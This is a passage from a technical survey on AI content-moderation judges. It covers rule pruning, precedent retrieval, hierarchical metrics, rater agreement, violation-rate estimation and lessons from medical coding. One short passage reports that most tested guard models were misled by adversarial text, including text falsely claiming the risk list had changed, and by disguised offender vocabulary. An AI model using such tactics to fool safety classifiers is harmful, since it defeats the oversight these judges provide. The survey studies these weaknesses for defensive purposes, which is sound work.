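| Off-topic | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| The other seven rules together | 0.10 | Not available |
| No rules broken | 0.24 | 0.60 |

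The model chooses the right rule with a probability of 0.50 when every rule is available. When it has only the shortlist, it wrongly clears the message with a probability of 0.60, so a person reviewing only uncertain verdicts might never see the message.

If "Insults" had started with a higher probability than "No rules broken", the model would have flagged the message under the wrong rule, and the forum would still have removed it. A missing rule can therefore lead to either a wrong category or a missed violation, depending on how well the remaining rules fit the message.

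The published recall for the binary verdict makes it possible to see what happened to violations on two of the tests.

| Test | Candidate rules | Right rule | Wrong rule | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateModerate | All | 54.3% | 42.2% | 3.5% |
| HateModerate | Retrieved | 44.1% | 46.2% | 9.7% |
| Six large communities | All | 62.3% | 12.1% | 25.6% |
| Six large communities | Retrieved | 66.0% | 5.7% | 28.3% |

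On HateModerate, missed violations rose from about 70 sentences to about 190. Wrong policy choices accounted for another 4 points of the loss, probably because the 41 hate speech policies are similar and one that remains after pruning often fits fairly well. In the six communities, pruning more than halved the share of violations flagged under the wrong rule. Some of that reduction came from better rule choices, but missed violations also rose by 2.7 points.

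A safety team could avoid most of this harm by using the full policy to decide whether to flag a text, and a shortlist only to categorize flagged texts. If the shortlist omitted the relevant rule, the system could miss the category, but the text would still be flagged. Rechecking every cleared text against the full policy would also work, but it would save little because most texts are harmless. Mazzoni and Failla tested neither arrangement.

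### Removing rules that nobody has broken

Mazzoni and Failla also shortened the list of rules without showing Jev any precedents. They kept only the rules that someone had broken in the available data, so each community had one fixed list.

In the six large communities, removing candidate rules improved every measure. Exact accuracy rose from 52.7% to 59.3%, the share of violations for which Jev named the right rule rose from 37.1% to 46.5%, and Jev missed fewer violations. Each of these communities had hundreds of recorded violations, so people probably seldom break the rules that had none.

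On the PluRule test set, the same method raised accuracy from 48.4% to 54.7% but lowered the share of violations matched to the right rule from 35.3% to 24.1%. The records contained too few cases to show which rules mattered. A team should therefore check how many cases it has reviewed before deleting a category because nobody has violated it. Even a long record doesn't justify deleting the category for a rare but severe harm, which may be absent from thousands of cases and still occur later.

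### Adding precedents and keeping every rule

Adding the five precedents without removing any rules raised Jev's exact accuracy by 5.2 points on the PluRule test set, 12.4 points in the six communities and 22.2 points on HateModerate. The 95% confidence intervals are all within 2 points of these figures. On both PluRule tests, Jev named the right rule more often and cleared about as many compliant comments as before. On HateModerate, it named the right rule more often and cleared more compliant comments, but it also missed more violations (3.5%, up from 1.8%).

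The PluRule test is difficult. In published results, GPT-5.2 scored 55.0% when it saw only the comment and 57.7% when it also saw the surrounding discussion and other context. Jev scored 53.6% with all the rules and precedents.

Laya gained much less. With every rule available, precedents lowered its accuracy by 1.4 points in the six communities and raised it by 1.4 points on the PluRule test set. On HateModerate, accuracy rose from 6.2% to 15.5%, but Laya flagged nearly every sentence with or without precedents. Pruning raised Laya's accuracy on the PluRule test set from 37.1% to 49.3%, but it still named the right rule for only 6.9% of violations and scored lower than a system that never flags anything.

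The wording of the rules mattered less than one might expect once Jev had precedents and a shortlist. On HateModerate, adding the written policies to the names on the shortlist left exact accuracy unchanged at about 51%. Replacing the policy names with arbitrary codes raised the accuracy of the binary verdict from 78.2% to 83.3%, perhaps because names that refer to hate prompt Jev to flag too much. However, Jev identified the right policy slightly less often with the codes.

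Precedents also helped Jev with the simpler question of whether a post is harmful, where there are no rules to prune. Jev's AUC rose from 0.893 to 0.936 on posts from Bluesky, with smaller gains on two older datasets of offensive posts. Laya also improved on the Bluesky posts but got worse on the two older datasets. On one of them, the share of posts it labeled offensive rose from 34% to 74%.

### Generative judges

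Mazzoni and Failla leave tests of generative judges under the same conditions to future work. In the deletion test by Li and colleagues, described earlier, Qwen3-4B with reasoning changed its answer to "safe" in 82% of cases after the broken rule was removed, which was then the correct answer. If a search had dropped the rule by mistake, each of those changes would have been a missed violation. Pruning errors are therefore more likely to mislead a judge that follows its policy closely than one that relies on its own concept of harm.

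Removing explanations from a policy can instead cause false flags. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* gave generative judges the full list of Bluesky's labels and varied how much of the rest of the policy they received. With only short label descriptions, the judges flagged far more posts than human annotators did. Adding the detailed rules, which include exceptions, roughly halved the flagging rates. A team that trims a policy should therefore separate prohibitions from exceptions, because removing a prohibition tends to cause misses, while removing an exception tends to cause false flags.

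*Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) also found that fuller policies help. Policies that a system drafted from web research did better than short definitions or human-written examples, with average F1 reaching 0.792 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.831 on Qwen2.5 7B.

Rules that models never cite in one sample of posts may still be needed for others. The Bluesky study asked two models to cite the parts of the policy behind their decisions, and 40% of the 177 rules were never cited by either one. The sample was 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated, so rules that matter mainly for other posts had little chance of being cited.

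The same study compared the full policy with examples of past decisions. On a random sample of posts, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with examples, but both scores are based on only about 27 unsafe posts (2.7% of the sample). The scores were also close on a sample with many more unsafe posts (0.83 and 0.84). The examples made requests to the commercial models about three times as expensive.

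The models produced these results when given typical examples of each label. When they instead received the examples most similar to the post, as Jev did, they flagged too much and performed worse. The way the examples were chosen may explain why their results differed from Jev's. The Bluesky models received ten similar posts for every harmful label and only ten safe posts in total, so a harmless post appeared beside dozens of harmful ones that resembled it. Jev received the five nearest posts regardless of the moderation decision, and many of them were compliant.

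### Letting the model pick the relevant rules

A model can also narrow the list of candidate rules on its own while the whole policy stays in its prompt. Li and colleagues trained a guard model called Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG) to do this in three stages.

1. It works out what the user is trying to do, including any intent hidden behind role-play or a hypothetical question.
2. It identifies the rules that seem relevant and assesses whether the text breaks them.
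3. It answers "safe", or "unsafe" with the numbers of the broken rules.

Because no rules have been deleted, the model can still cite one that it overlooked in the second stage, which it can't do with a retrieved shortlist.

LPG writes out only the verdict, because writing out the first two stages would be slow. For those stages, it passes ten internal vectors from one step to the next, four for the intent and six for the rules. During training, a larger model supplied written reasoning, and LPG learned to match its internal state to the one this reasoning would have produced.

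The training data contained about 40,000 cases. For most of the general safety data, the team drew a new list of 4 to 10 rules for each case and shuffled it, so that LPG couldn't rely on a rule's position. The lists for unsafe cases always included the violated rule.

LPG was then tested on two sets of policy questions. On a harder version of DynaBench, in which some policies were shuffled and others had the violated rule removed, LPG judged 72.2% of cases correctly, barely more than DynaGuard-8B's 71.8%. On GuardSet-X, LPG scored 96.9% and DynaGuard-8B 81.7%, but LPG had trained on other cases from that dataset. Averaged over both sets, LPG took 0.75 seconds per case, while Qwen3-4B took 8.4 seconds when it wrote out its reasoning.

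On the original DynaBench, LPG was slightly more accurate than the smaller DynaGuard-4B (73.9% against 71.8%) but had a much lower F1 for violations (61.3% against 69.9%). An operator who cares most about catching violations might therefore prefer DynaGuard there.

Li and colleagues varied the number of internal vectors on the harder DynaBench. Accuracy was 68.1% with no vectors, 72.2% with ten, and 73.5% with a larger number, which took about 50% longer than ten. Written reasoning reached about 73.1% but took nearly five times as long as the ten-vector version. In a separate test on GuardSet-X, accuracy fell by almost 20 points when they trained LPG without matching its state at the start of the verdict to the state that written reasoning produces at that point.

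These tests show that the internal reasoning helps, but they don't isolate the effect of the step that picks relevant rules. A fair test of that step would compare LPG with a version trained to assess every rule on the list.

### Deciding from cases alone

A moderation system can also work with no policy in the prompt. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CaseLaw, a four-step system developed at the social network Xiaohongshu.

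1. A model called NoteCap turns a post into a structured summary, with the core claim, the topic and several passages copied word for word.
2. An embedding search finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000 that moderators have labelled.
3. Each of these cases casts one vote for its own label, but only if it is similar enough to the new post. Every case has its own threshold, which is higher for cases where the risk is only implied.
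4. The label with the most votes wins. If no case is similar enough to vote, the post goes to a person.

The last step handles gaps better than the shortlist in Jev's test did. "Safe" is one of the labels, and the system chooses it only if similar safe cases vote for it, so it doesn't treat a lack of relevant cases in the library as evidence that the post is harmless.

To change the policy, moderators relabel the affected cases. Lu and colleagues tested this with 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, each labelled with one of four risk levels. They then added four exemptions, including one for factual discussion of a single person. Together, these exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts. The table gives precision and recall averaged over the four risk levels.

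| Method | Precision before | Recall before | Precision after | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with the policy, no examples | 49.8% | 49.8% | 45.9% | 46.1% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 77.2% | 76.6% | 65.1% | 65.6% |
| Class-RAG (fine-tuned, with policy and retrieved examples) | 79.5% | 78.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| CaseLaw | 84.6% | 83.9% | 82.9% | 82.8% |

CaseLaw lost less than 2 points after the change, but moderators had to update the library. The test also covered only severity within one kind of harm, using four labels. Lu and colleagues also report good results on a set with five broader categories, but neither test shows how voting would work with 40 or 400 labels.

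The ablations suggest that a long list would be difficult. Macro-F1 rose from 64.0% with 1,000 cases in the library to 78.4% with 20,000 and 83.8% with 40,000. Summary quality also mattered. On a balanced sample of 2,000 posts, precision for unsafe posts was 67.4% when the search used the raw text, 74.0% with an ordinary summary and 87.7% with NoteCap's. Near-duplicates could outvote more relevant cases, and macro-F1 fell to 69.5% when three-quarters of the library belonged to groups of near-duplicates.

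An uneven library reduced recall especially for the weakest label. The lowest recall of any label was 76.6% when every label had the same number of cases, but 51.4% when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest. Harm categories on a real platform differ in frequency by far more than eightfold, so moderators would have to limit the number of common cases in the library and search for rare ones.

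## Scoring a judge when some errors are nearer than others

Ordinary F1 treats every wrong category as equally wrong. A judge that labels a request for self-harm instructions "self-harm encouragement" scores no better than one that labels it "fraud". If the taxonomy has levels, a team can give partial credit for a wrong category in the right group, and this can change which judge scores higher even though no verdict has changed.

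### Partial credit for the right group

The usual method adds every label's ancestors (the groups above it in the tree) before comparing the labels. Let Y be the true labels with their ancestors, and Ŷ the predicted labels with theirs. Then:

hierarchical precision = |Ŷ ∩ Y| / |Ŷ|

hierarchical recall = |Ŷ ∩ Y| / |Y|

Hierarchical F1 is their harmonic mean. Suppose the true label is "self-harm instructions", in the group "self-harm".

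| Judge's answer | Flat score | Hierarchical precision | Hierarchical recall | Hierarchical F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm instructions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-harm encouragement | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Self-harm (group only) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Fraud | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These scores leave out the root, the single node above all the groups. *An Analysis of Hierarchical Text Classification Using Word Embeddings* (2018) also leaves it out of its definition, but *Evaluation Measures for Hierarchical Classification* (Kosmopoulos, Partalas and colleagues, 2013) includes it in some examples. With the root, the wrong sibling would score 0.67, the group alone 0.8, and even "fraud" 0.33, so scores from two studies are comparable only if both treat the root the same way. Harmless texts have no labels, which leaves recall undefined, so they need a separate false positive rate.

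Under hierarchical F1, a judge that always stops at the group scores 0.67 when the group is right. A judge that always names a category scores 1 when the category is right and 0.5 when only the group is right. Naming a category therefore gives a higher average score if the judge picks the right one in more than a third of the texts where it has the right group. This break-even point rises to 40% for the last step of a three-level tree and approaches 50% in deeper trees, so stopping scores better only when the judge is quite unsure.

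Plaud and colleagues give an example in which the usual rule, keeping only labels with a probability above 0.5, stops too early. The rule yields an expected hierarchical F1 of 0.50, and adding a less likely child category raises this to 0.55. Another measure penalises only the first missing level, however many the judge leaves out, and Kosmopoulos and colleagues warn that it tends to favour systems that stop early.

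A judge is right to stop at the group when the text doesn't contain enough information to choose a category within it, or when the operator would respond to all the group's categories the same way. If the category determines which team sees the case, stopping only passes the decision to someone else. Reporting how often the judge stops helps readers notice this.

### Counting several codes under one parent

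Sets of labels lose information when a text has several labels in one group. Falis, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *CoPHE*, fixed this for medical coding by counting how many codes fall under each parent. If a system predicts x codes under a parent and y are correct, the scores for that parent are:

- correct = min(x, y)
- false = max(x − y, 0)
- missed = max(y − x, 0)

In the CoPHE paper's example, a system predicts four codes under the parent 364 (364.11, 364.21, 364.3 and 364.41), while the true codes are 364.11, 364.24 and 364.9. The set-based method checks only whether 364 appears in both lists, so the prediction gets a perfect score at that level. CoPHE counts three correct and one false there. The table adds up the counts from all levels.

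| Method | Correct | False | Missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes only | 1 | 3 | 2 | 29% |
| Sets with ancestors | 4 | 4 | 2 | 57% |
| CoPHE | 6 | 5 | 2 | 63% |

Counting matters most when sibling codes exclude each other. A patient can have only one of the codes for malignant, benign and unspecified hypertension, but a system that assigns all three still gets full marks for the parent code under the set-based method.

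Falis and colleagues rescored three trained classifiers on the 50 most common MIMIC-III codes. The best classifier's F1 was 64.2% on codes alone, 68.5% with set-based hierarchical scoring and 66.5% with CoPHE. All three classifiers scored lower with CoPHE than with the set-based method, which suggests that the classifiers predicted too many or too few codes within families. Their ranking stayed the same. Falis and colleagues recommend reporting hierarchical scores alongside flat ones. *Can GPT-3.5 Generate and Code Discharge Summaries?* (2024) later used both hierarchical methods to score a language model.

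A harm judge makes the same kind of error when it returns both "instructions" and "encouragement" but only one applies. CoPHE would count this as one false positive in the self-harm group.

### When the ranking changes

Kosmopoulos and colleagues rescored the entries to two text classification contests from 2011 and 2012. The systems are long out of date, but only the scoring changed, so any change in rank comes from the metric. On a directory of web pages with almost 28,000 categories, the most accurate of 15 systems ranked third on hierarchical F1, and the eighth most accurate ranked eleventh.

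The largest jump came on a set of encyclopedia abstracts, where one system ranked last of 17 on accuracy but sixth on hierarchical F1. It returned an average of 10.6 labels per text, when the true average was under 2, because it listed every category on the path as well as the final one. Those extra labels counted as mistakes under accuracy but not under hierarchical F1, which adds them anyway. Much of the jump therefore came from the answer format, which a team should fix before comparing judges.

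Lim, Kim and colleagues (2025) give a more recent example in *H-DDx*. They asked 22 language models for five possible diagnoses in each of 730 synthetic patient cases. MediPhi, a small medical model, ranked 20th on whether its list included the final diagnosis, but second on hierarchical F1. However, the hierarchical score compared the list with a set of plausible diagnoses instead of only the final diagnosis, so the study doesn't separate the effect of hierarchical scoring from the effect of changing the target.

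One of their cases shows the risk of partial credit. The patient had bronchiectasis, a lung disease. GPT-4o listed it and scored 0.21, while MediPhi missed it and scored 0.57 because its other suggestions were closer to the reference set. This scoring may be fair for a list that a doctor will work through, but a high score for a near miss could be misleading when a judge has to name the specific harm.

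### Near in the tree, far in consequence

Giving a judge partial credit for choosing a neighbouring category assumes that neighbouring categories have similar consequences. Disclosures of self-harm and requests for self-harm instructions probably sit in the same group, but a user who discloses self-harm needs support, while a request for instructions needs a refusal. If the judge labels a request for self-harm instructions as a request for weapon instructions, the error crosses groups, but the operator blocks the request either way.

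Credit also depends on the tree's design. Plaud and colleagues point out that hierarchical F1 uses a label's depth as a measure of its specificity. A judge that chooses the wrong sibling loses half the score in a branch with two levels and a quarter in a branch with four, even if the mistakes are equally serious.

The alternative is to assign a penalty to each error directly. The values below are invented for a chatbot that offers support after a disclosure and refuses both kinds of instructions.

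| True category | Verdict: self-harm disclosure | Verdict: self-harm instructions | Verdict: weapon instructions | Verdict: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm disclosure | 0 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Self-harm instructions | 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Weapon instructions | 10 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Harmless | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

A judge's score is the average penalty per text. Suppose two judges each read 100 requests for self-harm instructions. The first labels 10 of them as disclosures, and the second labels 20 as weapon instructions. The first has a higher hierarchical F1 (0.95 against 0.80) but also a higher average penalty (1.0 against 0.2).

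No cost matrix for harm categories seems to have been published, so a team has to choose its own values, ideally with the people who handle the cases. It can then check whether other reasonable values change the ranking. Here the second judge stays ahead as long as the penalty for mistaking instructions for a disclosure is more than twice the penalty for mixing up the two kinds of instructions.

### Agreement with many categories

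Like Krippendorff's alpha, Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 correct the raw agreement between reviewers for chance. Both use the same formula:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

They differ in how they estimate chance. Kappa multiplies the two reviewers' rates of using each category and adds up the results. AC1, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* defines it, uses

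chance agreement = Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ) / (K − 1)

where K is the number of categories and πₖ is the average share of texts that the reviewers put in category *k*. In the calculated examples below, both reviewers use each category equally often.

| Situation | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers, 50% violations | 96% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Two answers, 5% violations | 96% | 0.58 | 0.96 |
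| 50 categories, equally common | 85% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 50 categories, 80% of texts in one | 85% | 0.58 | 0.85 |

*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls the low kappa in such skewed cases the "Kappa paradox" and offers AC1 as an alternative. But the low kappa is also a useful warning. In the second row, AC1 is 0.96 even though, when one reviewer flags a text, the other flags it only 60% of the time. With many categories, AC1 hardly corrects for chance, because its chance term can't exceed 1/K, or 2% for 50 categories. A team should therefore report raw agreement and kappa, along with agreement on each serious category.

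Agreement scores are also comparable only if the raters had the same number of possible answers. Rowe and colleagues report an AC1 of 0.645 for their taxonomy of AI harms, but their reviewers chose among three ratings (all, some or none of the labels correct) rather than the taxonomy's 59 labels. Verbal scales don't help much either. The familiar scale on which a kappa of 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial" is arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, and it doesn't apply to AC1.

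### Estimating the true violation rate

A judge's flag rate is not the violation rate, because it includes false flags and leaves out missed violations. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for both with a small human-labelled sample. Their formula, rewritten for violations, is:

true rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

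Suppose a judge flags 3% of 100,000 posts. In a sample with human labels, it catches 80% of 100 violations and wrongly flags 2% of 500 harmless posts. The estimated true violation rate is (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or 1.3%, less than half the flag rate.

The estimate is still very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to nearly 3%, mostly because 500 harmless posts are too few to measure a 2% false positive rate precisely. With 5,000 harmless posts, the interval narrows to roughly 0.8% to 1.8%.

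Human labelling alone can do better than the correction. If reviewers labelled 600 random posts and ignored the judge, they would estimate a rate of 1.3% to within about 0.9 percentage points. By Lee and colleagues' condition for large samples, the correction beats human labelling in this example only if the judge's false positive rate is below about 0.6%. When they tested seven judges on votes between chatbot answers, none was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labelling.

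The labelled sample can contain a larger share of violations than live traffic, which helps with rare harms. But the judge must have the same recall and false positive rate on both, so violations written for a test may give misleading results if they are easier to recognise. Reviewers also have to label some unflagged posts to find violations the judge missed.

The formula's denominator, recall minus the false positive rate, is called Youden's J. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends it for choosing a judge because it doesn't depend on how common violations are. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a low J magnifies any mistake in the estimated error rates. A judge's J can vary with the texts it judges. When Mistral Large marked biology answers from two models, its J was 0.09 for one and 0.38 for the other. Using the same judge error rates for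 both models can reverse the result of comparing them.

Changing the taxonomy can also change the judge's error rates, so each version needs its own estimates. The same human-labelled texts can be used for both versions if their policies forbid the same things.

To check whether the true rate is below a limit, instead of estimating it, a team can convert the limit into a flag rate, as *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does. For the judge above, a true rate of 1% corresponds to a flag rate of 0.02 + 0.78 × 0.01, or 2.78%. The observed flag rate would have to be below that by a margin that accounts for the uncertainty in both samples.

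### Comparing two taxonomies fairly

Scores at the most specific level are almost always lower for a taxonomy with more categories. In the study by Lim and colleagues, the same models scored about 60% at the level of ICD chapters and 10% to 20% at the most specific level. Comparing two taxonomies therefore requires a shared set of broad groups, with every category assigned to a group before the test. Reviewers should label the texts with these groups directly, because labels based on one taxonomy's definitions would favour that taxonomy.

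The table shows the minimum set of figures, with invented results for a policy with 6 categories and one with 60. The same judge classifies the same 1,000 violations and 1,000 harmless texts under each policy. The 6 categories are the shared groups.

| Figure | 6 categories | 60 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Harmless texts flagged | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| Violations placed in the right shared group | 82.0% | 84.6% |
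| Violations that only this policy placed correctly | 34 | 60 |
| Macro-F1 over the shared groups | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Right category at the policy's own lowest level | 82.0% | 71.0% |
| Kappa between reviewers at that level | 0.80 | 0.62 |

If the operator's response depends on the category, the average cost belongs here too, calculated from one matrix for both policies.

The longer policy scores 11 points lower at its own lowest level, but it places 2.6 points more violations in the right group. Whether that makes it better depends on what share of texts break a rule. If 1% do, then in every 10,000 texts the longer policy would place about 3 more violations in the right group and wrongly flag about 109 more harmless texts.

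## What carries over from medical codes to harm policies

Much of the evidence on long label lists comes from medical coding. Clinical notes differ from chat messages in several ways, some of which make this evidence a better guide to harm policies and some a worse one.

### Many codes per note, no violation in most messages

A clinical note nearly always needs codes. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) reports averages of 11.5 codes per document in MDACE and 14.8 in its own dataset, RD-IV-10. Most moderated text, by contrast, breaks no rule. Only 2.7% of posts in the random Bluesky sample described earlier were unsafe.

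Medical F1 scores are a weaker guide to moderation when few messages break a rule. A coding system that adds one wrong code to 12 right ones still has a precision of 92%. If 1% of messages break a rule, a judge that catches them all but also flags 1 in 100 harmless messages has a precision of only about 50%.

The same difference adds importance to the finding by de Almeida and colleagues that models seldom reject every medical code on a shortlist.

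### Whether MIMIC's codes are a sound standard

MIMIC's codes are an imperfect standard, partly because the hospital's coders saw more than researchers do. *From Documents to Spans* points out that the coders worked from the full chart. The public MIMIC-IV release contains discharge summaries, so many codes have no support in the available text. For example, one patient in the RD-IV-10 study has the code for cigarette dependence, but nothing in the document justifies it.

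*Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard* (2020) found signs that coders had left out some frequent MIMIC-III codes in up to 35% of cases. If a code is missing from 35% of the notes that should have it, a system that labels every note correctly will have a measured precision of 65% and an F1 of 0.79.

These faults weaken the absolute scores more than the comparisons between systems, because every system is scored against the same faulty labels. However, PLM-ICD had an advantage over Code Like Humans because it was trained on notes from the same hospital and could learn that hospital's habits, including its omissions.

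MDACE is a better standard because reviewers linked each code to a passage. Motzfeldt and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.97 for its inpatient charts, but it was measured after the reviewers had resolved their disagreements. MDACE also marks only about 1.2 passages per code, compared with 2.4 in RD-IV-10, so it can undercount the evidence a system finds.

A safety team can have the same problem with its own enforcement records. A moderator may have suspended a user because of earlier messages the judge never sees. Before treating these records as correct answers, the team should have reviewers relabel a sample using only the text the judge will receive.

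### One code book and many harm policies

The ICD has an official index and guidelines, and its coders train for several months. Harm policies have no shared equivalent. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) give the example of dating content, which may be acceptable in a product for adults but not in one for children. Their employer, the gaming platform Roblox, has 25 categories, including soliciting donations, paid random items and directing users off the platform.

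This is a reason to prefer a judge that reads its rules from the prompt, as *SingGuard* does, over a classifier trained on a particular hierarchy, which may need new examples whenever the policy changes. An operator can give *SingGuard* its full taxonomy, a subset or new rules for a particular field.

A guard model that can take a new policy as input won't necessarily apply it well. Nandwana and colleagues tested several models on BeaverTails, a publicly available safety dataset, and on 2,872 examples labelled under Roblox's policy. The scores are F1 for the binary verdict.

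| Model | BeaverTails | Roblox's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.7% | 3.5% |
| WildGuard | 84.4% | 15.1% |
| ShieldGemma | 84.8% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4o | 83.8% | 66.3% |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 87.3% | 79.6% |
| Roblox Guard 1.0, trained without synthetic data | 85.3% | 20.3% |

Four of the five competing or reduced models were within four points of Roblox Guard on BeaverTails, but all did much worse on Roblox's policy. Some of that gap probably reflects what each model was built to detect. WildGuard, for instance, answers a fixed set of questions about harm and refusal, so it isn't designed to flag a request for donations.

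Nandwana and colleagues trained Roblox Guard on synthetic data generated from policy documents that included Roblox's categories. Without that data, the model's score on Roblox's policy fell from 79.6% to 20.3%. Its success on that policy therefore came mainly from relevant examples, so this test doesn't support their claim that the model can adapt to unseen taxonomies. A team with an unusual policy will probably need relevant examples too.

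Other studies support this. In *UniGuard* (2026), adding safety policies to the training data raised a model's score from 64.78 to 70.26 on the benchmark that matched those policies but helped little on two others. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trained an image guard at one of five levels of strictness and tested it at all five. Models trained at the strictest or most lenient level did much worse at the other levels.

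A newer guard model isn't necessarily better on an unfamiliar policy. In tests by Kang and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 62% to 66% on social media rules but only 6% on rules drawn from the EU's privacy law. Llama Guard 2 scored 64% on the same privacy rules.

The results are more encouraging for *PolicyMem* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which turns each policy into a separate learned representation and measures how well a conversation matches it. It still detected unsafe responses well when the researchers held out each of five taxonomies in turn. Without retraining, adding or reordering policies doesn't change an existing policy's match score, though an added policy can still change the binary verdict. According to the paper's analysis, transfer is most likely when a new policy resembles a known one. It should therefore be more likely for violence, which appears in almost every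 taxonomy, than for a rule like Roblox's on paid random items, which few taxonomies have.

### Disguised text

Doctors write notes for other people to understand, but people who break a harm policy often disguise what they mean. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK charity that works against child sexual abuse imagery, found offenders using search terms that looked normal but had double meanings or worked in secret combinations. Ordinary words can also become insults. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "snowflake", which people use as a political insult and still use for the weather.

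A similarity search may match such a message to its harmless meaning and leave the relevant rule off the shortlist. No published test seems to measure how often this happens. But the system in the Code Like Humans study missed phrases such as "quit smoking" even in doctors' notes, whose writers weren't hiding anything.

Disguised text can also mislead a judge that sees the whole policy. Kang and colleagues found that most of the 19 guard models they tested were vulnerable to adversarial text, including passages that falsely said the list of risks had changed. With a shortlist, disguised text can mislead the search as well as the judge, so the medical retrieval results are probably too optimistic for harms that people try to conceal.

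### Lists that fit in one prompt

Medical coding systems use retrieval partly because 70,000 codes are too many for one prompt. A policy with 60 rules of 300 tokens each is 18,000 tokens long, which fits in one prompt for a current model, so retrieval is optional for most harm policies.

*Jev-Guard* (2026) directly compares a short policy with a full one in a system that checks the actions of AI agents. A program selects one branch of a policy tree, and a model then judges the case using only that branch's policy. This was faster than giving the model every policy, but 12.8 percentage points less accurate at judging whether actions were safe, a net difference of 11 cases out of 86.

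In the compliance domain, the program chose the right branch in all 41 cases, yet the reviewer judged only 18 correctly, compared with 33 when it had every policy. Choosing the wrong branch therefore doesn't explain the loss. The other policies may have contained something the reviewer needed. With the full prompt, however, the reviewer named categories from outside the relevant taxonomy in 115 of 128 cases, compared with 12 with the tree. The test is small, but it supports using every policy to decide whether a text is harmful and a shorter list to name the category.

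### An index of phrases

The medical tool most worth copying is the alphabetical index, which starts from a word in the note, such as "sepsis", and points to a code based on the word's context. Harm policies usually start from the rule, with a definition and a few examples. An index for a healthcare chatbot could contain entries like these invented ones.

| Phrase | Context | Rule |
|---|---|---|
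| "skip my insulin" | To lose weight | Eating disorders |
| "skip my insulin" | To make a supply last | Unsafe changes to medication |
| "skip my insulin" | Before surgery, on a doctor's advice | None |
| "saving up my pills" | With signs of despair | Self-harm |
| "saving up my pills" | To sell them | Illegal supply of medicines |
| "make weight by Friday" | With fasting or purging | Eating disorders |

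One phrase can lead to several rules, and one rule can have many entries. A harm index also needs entries that lead to no rule, because most messages are harmless.

No published moderation system seems to have a full index of this kind, but some have parts of one. *Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It builds a vocabulary of 3,904 derogatory English terms from Wiktionary, with smaller ones for French and Greek. Each entry describes the term's offensive and harmless meanings and names the group it targets. When a program finds a term in a text, a language model uses the entry to determine which meaning applies. A language model also checks the text for hate speech using a separate prompt without the vocabulary, and the system flags the text if either check does.

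On English tweets, Claude 3.7 Sonnet caught 76% of hate speech without the vocabulary and 89% with both checks, while precision barely changed, from 93% to 92%. The vocabulary check alone caught only 29%, so it can supplement a general judge but not replace one. With a smaller Llama-based model, the vocabulary raised recall but lowered precision, so F1 stayed at 0.82. The system covers only hate speech, and its entries map to targeted groups instead of policy rules.

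Companies already use a simpler index for child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Our Dynamic Lists* describes a list of coded terms that analysts expand and test every month. According to the foundation's *Keywords list*, the list grew from 453 entries in 2019 to 5,247 in December 2020. The moderation company Hive announced in *Protecting Children's Online Safety with Internet Watch Foundation* that it would build the list into its standard text model. BSR, a business consultancy, also mentions a Keyword Hub from the child-safety group Thorn and the industry's Tech Coalition that lets companies share known terms. These lists help find one kind of harm, so they don't help a judge choose between rules.

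A list of words without their contexts would flag too much. Franzese and colleagues cite an earlier study in which keyword matching had a false positive rate as high as 76% when separating hate speech from other offensive language. The 19 words in their own lexicon have 117 meanings, of which 73 are neutral. Such an index also needs regular updates, since a harmless word can become an insult at any time.

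Even a good index entry may not change the judge's decision. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight models on 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted communities sometimes use among themselves with pride. Adding definitions of hostile and reclaimed use changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. An index may therefore help more with terms the model doesn't know than with familiar ones whose meaning depends on the speaker.

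A team can limit the risk by adding the matching entries to the full policy instead of using them to remove rules. The judge can then still find the right rule if the index lacks a phrase.

### Sixty rules in a healthcare chatbot

Suppose a healthcare chatbot has a policy of 60 rules and receives 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 (1%) each break one rule. Putting those messages in the right category matters, as well as blocking them. Seo and colleagues recommend that clinical services record the type of each unsafe request and give the user a warning that fits the risk.

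The team is choosing between a flat judge, a top-down judge with six groups of ten rules, and a judge that sees a shortlist of ten retrieved rules. All the rates below are assumptions.

- The flat judge clears 6% of violations and names the wrong rule for 20% of those it flags.
- In its first step, the top-down judge clears 6% of violations, puts 4% in the wrong group and puts 90% in the right one. Within the right group, it names the right rule for 88%, names a wrong rule for 10% and clears 2%.
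- The shortlist includes the right rule for 92% of violations. When it does, the judge names that rule for 85%, names a wrong one for 10% and clears 5%.
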